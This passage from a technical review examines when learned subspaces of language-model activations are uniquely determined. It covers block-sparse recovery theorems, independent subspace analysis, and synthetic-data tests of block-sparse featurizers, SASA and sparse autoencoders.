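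A region's subspace describes how activations near the region's centre differ from one another, whatever the cause. Around the word "Tuesday", the same ten dimensions could include variation in the tense of the sentence, the position in the text and the topic. A block is supposed to hold the variation of one concept wherever that concept appears, so the two kinds of subspace may differ even when both methods work well.

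## When are the subspaces uniquely determined?

Two methods can reconstruct activations well and still find different subspaces, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that either has found the right ones. To conclude that the subspaces are right, we need identifiability, meaning that the data and the method's assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless relabelling. For a block dictionary, there are three separate questions: whether an activation determines which blocks are active once the dictionary is known, whether the activations determine the dictionary, and whether training finds it.

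### Finding the active blocks in a known dictionary

The active blocks can be ambiguous, as with the planes A, B and C from the previous section. The input (3, 4, 1, 0) combined (3, 4) in A with (1, 0) in B. But it is also the sum of (2, 4, 0, 0), which lies in A, and (1, 0, 1, 0), which lies in C. Both descriptions are exact and use two blocks, so we can't tell from this input alone whether B or C was active.

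*Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) starts from an exact condition for avoiding this. Codes with at most s active blocks are unique if and only if no nonzero code with at most 2s active blocks produces an activation of zero, because if two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would be such a code. The directions in any 2s blocks must therefore be linearly independent, which requires 2sb to be no larger than d. In the example, 2sb is 8 and d is only 4. SASA's settings for GPT-2 use 20 active blocks of six directions, so 2sb is 240 and d is 768, which satisfies this requirement.

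Nobody can check every set of 2s blocks in a large dictionary, so Eldar and colleagues use a simpler measure. Suppose the directions in each block have length 1 and are perpendicular. Let μ again be the largest overlap between two blocks' subspaces, measured by the dot product of a unit vector from each. It is 0 if all the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if two of them share a direction. Eldar and colleagues divide μ by the block size b and call the result block coherence, while Dalili and Mahdavi use μ itself. In terms of μ, the condition for exact recovery is

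s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

It guarantees that a method called block orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right code when there is no noise.

1. Project the activation onto every block and select the block with the longest projection.
2. Fit the coordinates of all the selected blocks together, to minimise the squared error.
3. Subtract this reconstruction from the activation, and repeat with the remainder until it is zero.

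To derive the condition, let L be the length of the largest contribution. The projection onto that contribution's block has length at least L − (s − 1)μL, because each of the other s − 1 contributions can cancel at most μL. The projection onto an inactive block has length at most sμL. The first choice is therefore correct if (2s − 1)μ < 1, which is the same condition rearranged. The remainder is again a sum of contributions from the active blocks, so the same argument covers every later choice.

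| Overlap μ | Active blocks guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 25 |

Knowing the blocks gives a guarantee for more active planes. If single directions from different planes also overlap by up to 0.05, the corresponding guarantee for single directions covers only ten active latents, or five planes. Eldar and colleagues also prove that, under the same condition, the right code is the one with the smallest sum of block norms among all codes that reconstruct the input exactly.

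The condition can't be relaxed in general. For example, the four unit vectors from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners have pairwise dot products of −1/3 and sum to zero. Using a separate copy of the tetrahedron for each of two coordinates turns these vectors into four planes in six dimensions. Then μ = 1/3, so the condition covers one active block but not two. With two active blocks, the representation isn't always unique, because the coordinates (1, 0) in each of the first two planes produce the same activation as (−1, 0) in each of the other two.

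A block-sparse autoencoder selects all its blocks at once, which requires a stronger condition. If it projects onto the true blocks, as a Grassmannian BSF with the right dictionary would, the projection onto every active block must be larger than the projection onto any inactive one. So (2s − 1)μ must be less than the ratio of the shortest contribution to the longest. With μ = 0.05 and four active blocks, the shortest contribution must be more than 35% as long as the longest. With ten active blocks, it must be more than 95% as long. Selecting blocks one at a time avoids this requirement because it removes the longest contributions first.

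Large dictionaries can't make μ as small as they like. For G blocks of b dimensions, adding up the squared overlaps of all pairs gives

μ² ≥ (Gb/d − 1)/(G − 1).

With SASA's 4,096 blocks of six directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.087, so the guarantee covers at most six active blocks. SASA uses 20. For Mistral 7B, μ is at least 0.041, and the guarantee covers SASA's ten active blocks only if μ is below 0.053. A dictionary with μ that low may exist, but it would have to be close to the best possible, since even a typical pair of randomly oriented eight-dimensional subspaces overlaps by about 0.08.

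Recovery can still succeed when the condition isn't met, because the condition allows for the worst combination of blocks and coordinates. In the GPT-2 example, 20 contributions of length 1 can produce a projection of length 1.7 or more in an inactive block in the worst case, but the typical length is about 0.4 if the contributions point in random directions. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) gives a somewhat less strict condition by adding up a block's overlaps with the others instead of assuming that every overlap is as large as the largest. It also allows blocks of different sizes, but still requires any two subspaces to meet only at the origin.

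### What independence determines

Some of the strongest uniqueness results for the dictionary itself concern ISA. Two independent sources can also be treated as one larger source. Theis rules out this merging by requiring every source to be irreducible, as the weekday ring is.

Theis's theorem states that the irreducible subspaces are unique up to their order and an invertible linear map inside each subspace, provided the data have finite variances and no Gaussian part that is independent of the rest. Szabó and colleagues note that whitening reduces this map to a rotation or reflection. Theis only sketched the proof, as did *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, proved uniqueness for data with finite covariance and pointed out that the data also determine the dimensions of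 the subspaces.

Gaussian sources can make the subspaces ambiguous, as they do the components in ICA. If two perpendicular planes hold four independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1, any other two perpendicular planes in that four-dimensional space fit equally well. Theis shows that the subspaces outside the Gaussian part remain unique. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, proved that the division into Gaussian and non-Gaussian parts is unique exactly when the non-Gaussian part has the smallest possible dimension.

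A bigger obstacle for language models is that concepts such as weekdays and months aren't exactly independent. If such dependencies link every concept to some other, the only irreducible source may be the whole activation. The theorem would still hold, but its unique decomposition would be useless because it wouldn't separate any concepts. One can look for the most independent subspaces instead, but Theis warns that they need not be unique and can depend on the algorithm.

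Theis illustrated the problem by running ordinary ICA on a mixture of one two-dimensional source and one one-dimensional source. Over 100 runs, none of the three algorithms tested recovered the original mixing matrix. Two of them did find the right subspaces, leaving only the choice of basis inside the plane undetermined. This is encouraging for ISA, but the sources in this test really were independent.

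These theorems also assume that A is invertible, which rules out superposition. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) allows more sources than dimensions, but requires each source to be one-dimensional. If no two directions are parallel, the directions of all the non-Gaussian sources are unique up to order and scale. This suggests that superposition doesn't by itself destroy uniqueness, but the theorem doesn't cover subspaces with dependent coordinates.

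#### When the mixing is nonlinear

If concepts combine nonlinearly, independence alone does not determine the subspaces, because infinitely many transformations turn the data into independent variables that mix the true sources. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) recovers whole subspaces by also using an observed label for each input, such as its category or origin.

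The theorem assumes that we know how the sources are grouped, that the groups are independent given the value of a label, and that the label changes their distributions in sufficiently varied ways. If the groups have n dimensions in total, the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of the label. Ten planes have 20 dimensions, so they require 41 values, such as 41 types of document. The sources are then determined up to the order of the groups and an invertible map within each group.

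This map may be nonlinear, so a ring could be recovered as a different closed curve with unevenly spaced points. The theorem also requires that different sources never produce the same observation, which again excludes subspaces that together have more dimensions than the activation. For the additive block model, the theorem is more a fallback for when the blocks don't combine by addition than an improvement on the linear theorems.

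### What block sparsity determines

Block sparsity can determine the subspaces uniquely even when the dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, consider a true dictionary in which different codes with s active blocks always give different activations. Suppose a second dictionary, with the same number and size of blocks, can reproduce every such activation using only s blocks. Then its blocks span the same subspaces as the true ones, though possibly in a different order and with a different basis for each.

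The case s = 1 shows why. Each plane in the true dictionary must fit inside the union of the second dictionary's planes. Two different planes through the origin share at most a line, and a finite number of lines can't fill a plane, so the second dictionary must contain the plane itself. For larger s, the same argument applies to the space spanned by each set of s blocks. Two sets that share all but one of their blocks have spans that meet exactly in the span of the shared blocks, so intersecting such spans repeatedly recovers the single blocks.

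Allowing any invertible map within a block leaves more ambiguity than allowing only rotations. Such a map can stretch one coordinate, turning a ring into an ellipse, so that the block norm varies with the day. Requiring the directions in each block to be perpendicular and of length 1, as the Grassmannian BSF does, leaves only rotations and reflections.

Kong and Lucey's theorem extends a result for single directions from *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011). Under Hillar and Sommer's conditions, any algorithm that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit has found the original dictionary and codes. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that, for single directions, this kind of uniqueness usually still holds when the data are noisy.

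The block theorem requires the data to include every combination of s blocks, which at SASA's GPT-2 settings is far more than any dataset could contain. Fewer combinations might be enough, but Kong and Lucey don't say how many. The theorem also requires every possible setting of the coordinates. Seven weekdays don't fill a plane, so a dictionary with spare blocks could give each day its own block and still use only one block at a time.

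The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the block size, but *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2011) points out that the block structure is usually unknown and has to be estimated. The theorem does not include an encoder. It compares dictionaries by the best codes that exist for them, even if a single linear map followed by a gate could not compute those codes.

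### Four ambiguous cases

The missing conditions matter, because simple combinations of concepts can leave the subspaces ambiguous.

#### Two rings that always appear together

Suppose one ring lies in the plane of the first two axes of a four-dimensional space and another in the plane of the last two, and every input contains both. Their contributions add up to (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β), where α and β are the positions on the two rings. A dictionary with the right two planes reconstructs this sum exactly, but so does one with any other two planes that together span the space. Limiting the number of active blocks to two doesn't rule out the wrong planes, since both dictionaries satisfy that limit.

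The group lasso can even favour the wrong planes. As in Hyvärinen and Hoyer's version of ISA, a low sum of block norms reliably indicates the correct planes only if concepts are often absent. Suppose one block is spanned by (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0) and (0, 0.707, 0, 0.707), and the other by (0.707, 0, −0.707, 0) and (0, 0.707, 0, −0.707). When both rings are present and α and β are uniform and independent, the block norms add up to 1.80 on average, compared with 2 for the correct planes. The correct planes have the lower average over all inputs only if about a third or more of the inputs contain just one ring.

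ISA solves this case because two independent rings are irreducible and not Gaussian. But if the rings always turn together, so that β = α, the contributions all lie in a single plane and form one larger ring. No method can then separate them using these activations.

#### Two rings that never appear together

Now suppose that each input contains one ring or the other. Two planes can represent each input with one active block, and so can a single four-dimensional block. Both arrangements reconstruct the inputs exactly, with the same number of active blocks and the same sum of block norms. SASA's nuclear-norm penalty doesn't distinguish them either, since both use the same four directions. If the dictionary has a limited number of blocks, merging the planes is better because it frees a block for another concept.

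ISA merges the rings too, since the presence of one implies the absence of the other. For the same reason, Dalili and Mahdavi's model and Huang and Hahn's argument can give different answers for the same activations. The model treats concepts as separate subspaces, while the argument puts mutually exclusive features in one subspace. By Engels and colleagues' definition, the two rings are separate features because they never occur together. The ambiguity is partly about what should count as one concept. Only a block size of two prevents the merger here, and it would also exclude every concept that needs more dimensions.

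#### Subspaces that share a direction

Two planes in a three-dimensional space share a line, which makes their contributions ambiguous when both are active. Suppose concept P uses the first two axes and concept Q uses the last two. For the activation (1, 2, 1), P might contribute (1, a, 0) and Q might contribute (0, 2 − a, 1), for any value of a.

The group lasso gives a = 1 because that minimizes the sum of norms, at 2.83 compared with 3.24 for a = 0. But the activation contains no evidence for this choice, which comes from the penalty. Inputs that each contain only one of the concepts could still reveal both planes, so the dictionary may be identifiable even though the coordinates aren't. In that case, one could trust that both concepts are present, but not the input's coordinates within each plane.

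#### One subspace cut in two

A dictionary can also contain two blocks that span the same plane. One might respond to points near the horizontal axis and the other to points near the vertical axis. Each input is still reconstructed exactly from one block, so neither a limit on active blocks nor the group lasso removes the extra block.

SASA's nuclear-norm penalty favors a single block over this two-block arrangement because it penalizes both blocks. For a ring of radius 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.19 with one block and 0.33 with the two-block arrangement.

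A concept is split in a different way when it has more dimensions than a block. A four-dimensional concept, such as the two rings that always appear together, can be divided into two planes in infinitely many ways. Only the four-dimensional space is identifiable, so what each plane represents could change from one training run to the next. The nuclear norm can't fix this, because it can't make a block larger.

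### SASA's recovery theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi turn the comparison between one block and two into a general theorem. They consider a single concept whose contributions are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension d_c. They assume that the block size is at least d_c, that only one block may be active on each input, and that the penalty strength is positive and below t²/d_c. Any dictionary and encoder that minimize the loss then use the same block for almost every input, and that block's reconstruction map covers exactly the concept's subspace. The map is the same in every such solution, although the block it belongs to can differ.

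The proof tracks how the sphere's variance is divided among the blocks. Even if a block receives inputs from only a small region of the sphere, those inputs vary along all d_c directions. Dividing the inputs between blocks therefore incurs the penalty again for the same directions, and the reduction in reconstruction error is never large enough to offset this.

The theorem's main contribution is to rule out a split concept. Recovering the subspace is easy in this setting, because every activation lies in it and any d_c linearly independent activations span it. The difficult part of the original problem, separating concepts that overlap in the same activation, doesn't arise.

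The two-ring cases don't arise either, because there is only one concept. The theorem also doesn't cover weekdays, which occupy only a few points of their plane, or a helix, which doesn't fill a sphere. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that the result concerns the optimum with unlimited data and doesn't show that a learned encoder selects the right blocks when concepts are superposed.

### Does a subspace need fewer samples?

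Every training example for an autoencoder requires a pass through the language model. On Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing the activations took about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. They argue that learning whole subspaces could reduce the time spent producing activations, because a dictionary that splits a concept needs training examples for every fragment.

They compare two bounds, both for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere. To estimate the concept's subspace with an error of at most ε and a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

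n ≥ 128 d_c² log(2d/δ) (t/ε)²

samples. For a split dictionary that uses one of N fixed directions per input, seeing every direction at least once with the same probability requires at least

n ≥ (N − 1) log(N(1 − δ)/δ).

For a plane in 768 dimensions, with 10% error and 95% confidence, the first formula gives about 530,000 samples. The circle needs 16 lines at this error, so the second formula gives 86 samples. The bounds therefore show no advantage for learning a plane.

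But the number of lines grows quickly with the dimension. The table gives the minimum number of lines for the same error and confidence, calculated from the area of the sphere that each line can cover.

| Concept's dimension | Lines, at least | Samples to see every line, at least | Samples sufficient for the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 86 | 530,000 |
| 4 | 2,300 | 25,000 | 2.1 million |
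| 6 | 290,000 | 4.6 million | 4.8 million |
| 7 | 3.2 million | 57 million | 6.5 million |

The bounds favour the subspace from seven dimensions upwards, but the comparison assumes that a dictionary can use only one direction per input. At seven dimensions, a dictionary that can use seven directions per input needs only seven in total, so the subspace no longer has an advantage.

The two bounds also measure different things, since one is a sufficient number of samples and the other is a necessary number. In this noise-free setting, two samples that aren't parallel determine a plane exactly, so 530,000 is a huge overestimate. In low dimensions too, a subspace may well need fewer samples than its fragments, but these formulas don't show it. A realistic comparison would have to include noise and other concepts, which are the main reasons an autoencoder needs so much data.

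### Does training find the right blocks?

Even a unique dictionary can be hard to find, because training only follows the slope of the loss. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021) studies an autoencoder with a tied encoder, like the Grassmannian BSF, and a block soft-threshold, like the Group Lasso BSF. It proves that gradient descent brings each decoder block close to the true one if the blocks start close enough.

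The proof has two steps. First, if the decoder is near the truth and the blocks barely overlap, there is a threshold that selects exactly the active blocks. Second, once the encoder selects the right blocks, the average gradient points close enough to the true dictionary that each update reduces the error. The proof guarantees that training gets near the true blocks, but not that it recovers them exactly.

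The first step needs a small correction. Theodosis and colleagues bound the interference using Eldar and colleagues' block coherence, which is μ divided by the block size b, but the interference depends on μ itself. For example, if two planes overlap by 1/3, a contribution of length 1 in one can have a projection of length 1/3 onto the other, but the published bound is only 1/6. The argument still works with μ, but it requires less overlap or fewer active blocks.

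Several other assumptions are also demanding:

- Every block is equally likely to be active, and the coordinates of different active blocks are uncorrelated.
- The lengths of the contributions have upper and lower limits.
- The number of active blocks is at most log d, which is six for GPT-2 small if the logarithm is natural.
- Training uses the average gradient over unlimited data.
- Each decoder block starts within a distance δ of its true block, where δ is at most 1 and has to shrink as d grows.

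The last assumption excludes ordinary random initialization. A randomly oriented plane in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given plane, so the distance between them is nearly 2 even with the best choice of basis. The theorem therefore shows that the true dictionary attracts nearby solutions, but not how training gets near it.

None of these theorems covers the Vanilla BSF or SASA, which train a free encoder with a top-k gate from a random start on superposed concepts. For such an encoder, the true dictionary might not give the lowest loss. If selecting all the blocks at once leads to wrong choices for some inputs, rotating the dictionary's blocks slightly could make those mistakes rarer and reduce the total error. Training would then move away from the true subspaces, even if the activations determined them uniquely.

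## Do the methods recover known subspaces in synthetic data?

Theory doesn't establish whether training finds the right blocks when several concepts overlap in each activation. Researchers can test this directly with synthetic data. They choose the subspaces, build each artificial activation by adding random points from a few of them, and compare the trained blocks with the true subspaces. Real activations don't allow this comparison because nobody knows their true subspaces.

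### 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions

After the paper on the weekday circle, Engels worked with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann on an SAE that would learn such circles directly, and described the results in *Negative Results on Group SAEs* (2025). Their synthetic data contained 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. Two random unit vectors a and b defined each circle, with points at a cos θ + b sin θ. Each circle had a 1% chance of appearing in an activation, so each activation was the sum of points from 16 circles on average.

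The researchers first trained two ordinary SAEs, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents. They learned directions that lay almost exactly in the planes of the circles, although they recovered only about half of the variance. Four directions per plane would have been enough, but the larger SAE learned about twice as many per plane as the smaller one, splitting the same circles more finely.

They then grouped the latents into pairs and replaced the L1 penalty with the group lasso. Both latents in a pair settled in the same plane, but they also pointed in the same direction. Duplicates lower the penalty. A single latent with a code of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two identical latents with codes of 0.5 give the same reconstruction with a penalty of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.707. The researchers fixed this by penalizing positive dot products between the directions in a pair, which made the directions perpendicular.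 Paiton and colleagues had used a similar penalty in 2020, and the Grassmannian BSF rules out duplicates.

Several pairs still shared each plane, a second problem that the researchers never really solved. One likely cause is that the codes, like those of an ordinary SAE, couldn't be negative, so even an ideal solution would need four pairs per circle. BSFs and SASA avoid this problem by allowing negative codes.

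Engels also tested whether training could correct a bad grouping. Engels shuffled the latents of an SAE trained on synthetic data among the groups and resumed training, but this didn't move them into the right groups. The group lasso gives a lower loss when related latents are already together, but it has no term that brings separated ones together. One proposed remedy was to periodically regroup the latents according to which were active together, but the team never tried it.

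Another approach was to learn the groups by giving each latent a position in a plane, pulling together latents that were active together and pushing the others apart. In a toy version, this worked well when only one pair could be active at a time. When each pair was active independently with probability 0.1, the method still found the pairs, but chance co-occurrences bent the arrangement into a ring.

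### A test with eight kinds of shape

Fel and colleagues built a less crowded test with more varied shapes. It had 128 concepts in 128 dimensions. Half of the concepts were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, which span two or three dimensions each. They gave each shape a random orientation and rescaled it to the same average size, because a Swiss roll's large coordinates would otherwise have dominated training. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen concepts, with no noise. They used 300,000 activations for training and 100,000 for evaluation.

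They scored recovery one concept at a time.

1. Find the block whose activity best predicts when the concept is present.
2. Take only the inputs that contain the concept.
3. Reconstruct the concept's contribution from that block alone.
4. Calculate R² = 1 − (squared error)/(variance of the true contribution), where 1 means perfect recovery.

An SAE has no blocks, so for each concept they chose the latents that fitted best, as many as the concept has dimensions. For a circle they chose two, which is enough in principle because they allowed the SAE's codes to be negative.

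| Method | Mean R², original version | Mean R², modified version |
|---|---|---|
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 | |

The score measures whether one unit holds the whole concept, so a method can reconstruct activations well and still score badly. Suppose an SAE represents a circle with four lines, 45 degrees apart, and uses the nearest line for each point. Together, the four lines explain 95% of the circle's variance. But any two are active on only half of the points, so the best two explain only 48%. An SAE that scores 0.53 could therefore still reconstruct the data well overall. The average also includes the 64 segments, which a single direction models correctly, so it doesn't show how much worse the SAE did on the curved shapes.

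The MFA of Shafran and colleagues scored low for a different reason. It cannot add up contributions from several regions, and there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four concepts out of 128, too many for each combination to have its own region. The MFA's full reconstruction explained only about 47% of the variance. Fel and colleagues raised the recovery score to 0.88 by selecting the few learned subspaces that best fitted each activation and solving for all their coordinates together. They sometimes followed this with brief block-sparse training, so the improved score may not come from the original subspaces alone.

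The two changes to SMixAE described earlier raised its score to 0.85. Its original authors had already noted that it failed on this task.

The researchers tried several block sizes, dictionary sizes and numbers of active blocks, and reported each method's best result. The best Vanilla BSF had 256 blocks of four directions, with four blocks active at a time. This matches the number of concepts in each synthetic activation, which we don't know for real activations.

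SAE performance also depends on the sparsity level. In an earlier test with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at several sparsity levels. Small groups of latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active, and worse when fewer or more were.

### Ten random starts

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) examined the Grassmannian BSF in more detail. Their data closely resembled those of Fel and colleagues, with 64 segments and 64 curved manifolds in 128 dimensions and four concepts per activation. They used 256 blocks of three directions each and kept four blocks active. In a second dataset, some concepts tended to appear together.

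They compared the BSF with an SAE that had the same number of parameters. They also used two methods that group an SAE's latents after training, based on when the latents are active.

| Method | Mean R², independent concepts | Mean R², correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
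| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When concepts were independent, regrouping recovered much of what the single latents missed. Correlations between concepts made it less reliable, because latents for two different concepts may be active together when the concepts occur together. Partial correlation lost less accuracy than ValuePCA, presumably because it discounts links between two latents that other latents can explain. The BSF's score didn't change, which is an advantage for language, where related concepts often appear together.

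The researchers then trained ten BSFs on the same data, changing only the random starting point. A single block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus. The BSFs recovered the other shapes well in some runs and badly in others. To measure splitting, the researchers counted the blocks needed to reach an R² above 0.8 for each concept. Each concept needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight, and they counted more than eight as a failure.

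Every concept had a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so every shape could be learned. Most blocks had a close match in other runs, with nearly the same pattern of activity. The exceptions were mainly blocks for concepts that tended to split. The correlated data gave similar results. Block-sparse training therefore seems fairly stable here, but a single run can't show which concepts were split by chance.

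Concepts split with dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks. With 128, there was exactly one block per concept, so each concept that used two blocks left another without its own. Allowing more active blocks made recovery worse. With eight active blocks for four active concepts, every concept split, presumably because there was room to use two blocks for each.

### Why the two BSF scores differ

The score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported on very similar data. The Grassmannian BSF's tied encoder may explain part of the difference. It projects the whole activation onto each block, so a block with exactly the right subspace also picks up parts of the other three contributions. On average, each of these has 3/128 of its squared length in any given three-dimensional subspace, so together they add an error of about 7%. This would limit even a perfect block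 to about 0.93, which is at the bottom of Fel and colleagues' range but still far above 0.77.

Dictionary size is unlikely to explain the rest, since Fel and colleagues' best Vanilla BSF also had 256 blocks and four active. The selection of results could matter more, because Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best, while Jerpelea and Ananthram used one standard configuration. If recovery varies from run to run, picking the best result of a sweep will favour runs with few splits. Jerpelea and Ananthram also left out the learned scale γ and may have trained for a different length of time.

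The two papers don't give enough information to separate these causes. Running all three BSFs at the same settings from ten random starts would show whether the free encoder reduces splitting or the higher scores mostly reflect tuning. 0.77 is probably the better estimate for an untuned Grassmannian BSF on such data, while 0.93 to 0.97 is probably the better estimate of what a BSF can achieve when researchers know enough to tune it.

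### How a concept splits between two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram plotted the split concepts and found that the two blocks usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the same subspace. For example, one block might hold a plane of a helix's subspace and the other the remaining direction. SAEs usually split a curve differently, with each latent covering a different stretch.

They followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the concept around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first became more similar, reaching about twice the overlap of random blocks, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

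Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks first learn the concept's strongest directions of variation. Each block then learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once each block accounts for variation that the other misses, removing either would raise the loss, so gradient descent keeps both.

The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. Two perpendicular parts reconstruct a concept best when both are active, but with a limit of four active blocks for four concepts, using two on one concept leaves only two for the other three. The pairs were active together more often than chance, but still not very often. Removing the auxiliary loss or a schedule that gradually changes the number of active blocks made no significant difference to splitting.

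At least when a block is large enough for the whole concept, such a split is probably a poor local solution, because one block could represent the concept and leave the second slot free. Some of the ten runs found that solution. SASA's nuclear-norm penalty wouldn't necessarily remove the split, because the two blocks hold different directions, and the penalty on those directions can be the same whether they are in one block or two.

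### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy, Tournament Top-K, prevents overlapping blocks from being active on the same input. It measures overlap only over the directions the blocks actually use.

1. Train with the ordinary rule for about 16 passes through the data, so that the blocks begin to specialize.
2. For each input, rank the blocks by their norms and accept the first one.
3. Consider the next block. If its overlap with an accepted block is above 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted block. Otherwise, accept it.
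4. Repeat step 3 until there are k accepted blocks.
5. If the overlap between two blocks ever rises above 0.5, make the block with more wins the permanent winner. From then on, exclude the loser whenever the two compete.

In the earlier example with planes A, B and C, ordinary selection picked A and C, although A and B would have reconstructed the input exactly. Tournament Top-K accepts A, skips C, which lies at 45 degrees to A, and then accepts B, which is perpendicular to A.

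The main purpose, however, is to change what the blocks learn. Two blocks that share a concept can no longer each reconstruct part of it on the same input. Each is instead trained to reconstruct the whole concept when it is selected, so their subspaces become more similar until the overlap passes 0.5 and one block takes over the concept.

Two thresholds are necessary because many pairs of blocks that come to represent different concepts overlap early in training, when they look like pairs that will split a concept. An overlap above 0.1 identifies a true split only about a third of the time, so skipping a block at this level has to be reversible. If the two blocks don't share a concept, the temporary exclusion has little effect and they develop separately.

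On the correlated dataset, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The BSF's mean R², a different measure, is also 0.77.) The mean R² also increased. The gain is substantial, but the true subspaces in this dataset have random orientations and rarely overlap much. A real network may contain distinct concepts whose subspaces overlap by more than 0.1. Tournament Top-K would then prevent both from being active on the same input, and one block might eventually always win over the other.

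### Merging across two models

A block can also merge concepts that belong to different models. Jerpelea and Ananthram found this with a block crosscoder, which learns one shared code for a pair of models but has a separate decoder for each. They tested it on 64 concepts shared by both models and 32 unique to each model.

The crosscoder often put a concept found only in the first model into the same block as one found only in the second. In a three-dimensional block, for instance, the first model's decoder could use two coordinates for a circle while the second model's decoder used the remaining coordinate for a segment. An ordinary crosscoder latent has only one number, so it can't keep two independent concepts apart. Someone comparing the two models might wrongly conclude from a merged block that they share a concept. Reserving some blocks for each model made such mergers much rarer.

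### Concepts with up to 16 dimensions

The shapes so far span at most three dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested larger subspaces in the synthetic experiment described earlier, in which each activation combined four concepts and TopK SAEs split some of them. They compared the SAEs at the same number of active coordinates with SASA, which used four active blocks with either 16 or eight directions each. They switched off the nuclear-norm penalty to isolate the effect of block size.

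A 16-dimensional concept took 1.2 blocks on average when blocks had 16 directions (the minimum is one) and 2.1 when they had eight (the minimum is two). The corresponding counts for the SAEs were 31.8 and 646.8 latents.

These counts don't measure quite the same thing. The SAE counts depend on how much each latent contributed to the reconstruction. For SASA, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the blocks whose directions together covered 90% of the concept's subspace, so a block could count even if the encoder often failed to select it. The share of variance explained inside each concept's subspace is a fairer comparison.

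| Method | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 64 active latents | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| SASA, four blocks of 16 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| SAE, 32 active latents | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| SASA, four blocks of eight | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

With blocks of 16, SASA explained more than the SAE for concepts of every size shown except one-dimensional ones. With blocks of eight, it avoided the SAE's collapse on 16-dimensional concepts but did worse on those with one, four and 12 dimensions. A 12-dimensional concept needs two blocks of eight, so four concepts can need more than the four blocks available. SASA also had an advantage because its number of active blocks matched the true number of concepts.

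### How much can data built to fit the model prove?

All these datasets add up points from separate subspaces, as the block model assumes, so a mismatch between that model and the data can't explain a method's failure on them. The splits that Jerpelea and Ananthram found are therefore strong evidence of a weakness in training. A high score shows only that a method can work when activations have this structure. The low score for MFAs shows that they can't represent sums, but not whether real activations are better described as sums or as regions.

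The tests also differ in how crowded the activation space is, measured roughly by the total dimension of all the concepts divided by the dimension of the activation.

| Dataset or dictionary | Total dimension divided by activation dimension | Active at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues' mixed shapes | 1.9 | 4 |
| The 1,600 circles | 16 | 16 on average |
| SASA's dictionary for GPT-2 | 32 | 20 |

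The last row describes a trained dictionary, and nobody knows how many concepts GPT-2 contains. But if the dictionary's size is even roughly right, the mixed shapes are a much easier problem than GPT-2. The circles are closer to GPT-2 in difficulty, but the researchers tested them only with an early design that had nonnegative codes.

Crowding can be a serious problem even for single directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the same ratio of 32, and about 20 directions active at a time. Three kinds of SAE explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. In another version, where some directions appeared more often than others, every SAE found only the most common ones.

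Nearly perfect reconstruction also does not guarantee recovery. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data in which some features occurred only together with others. All reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. The typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest learned direction, and the SAEs' codes had about ten times as many active latents as the true codes.

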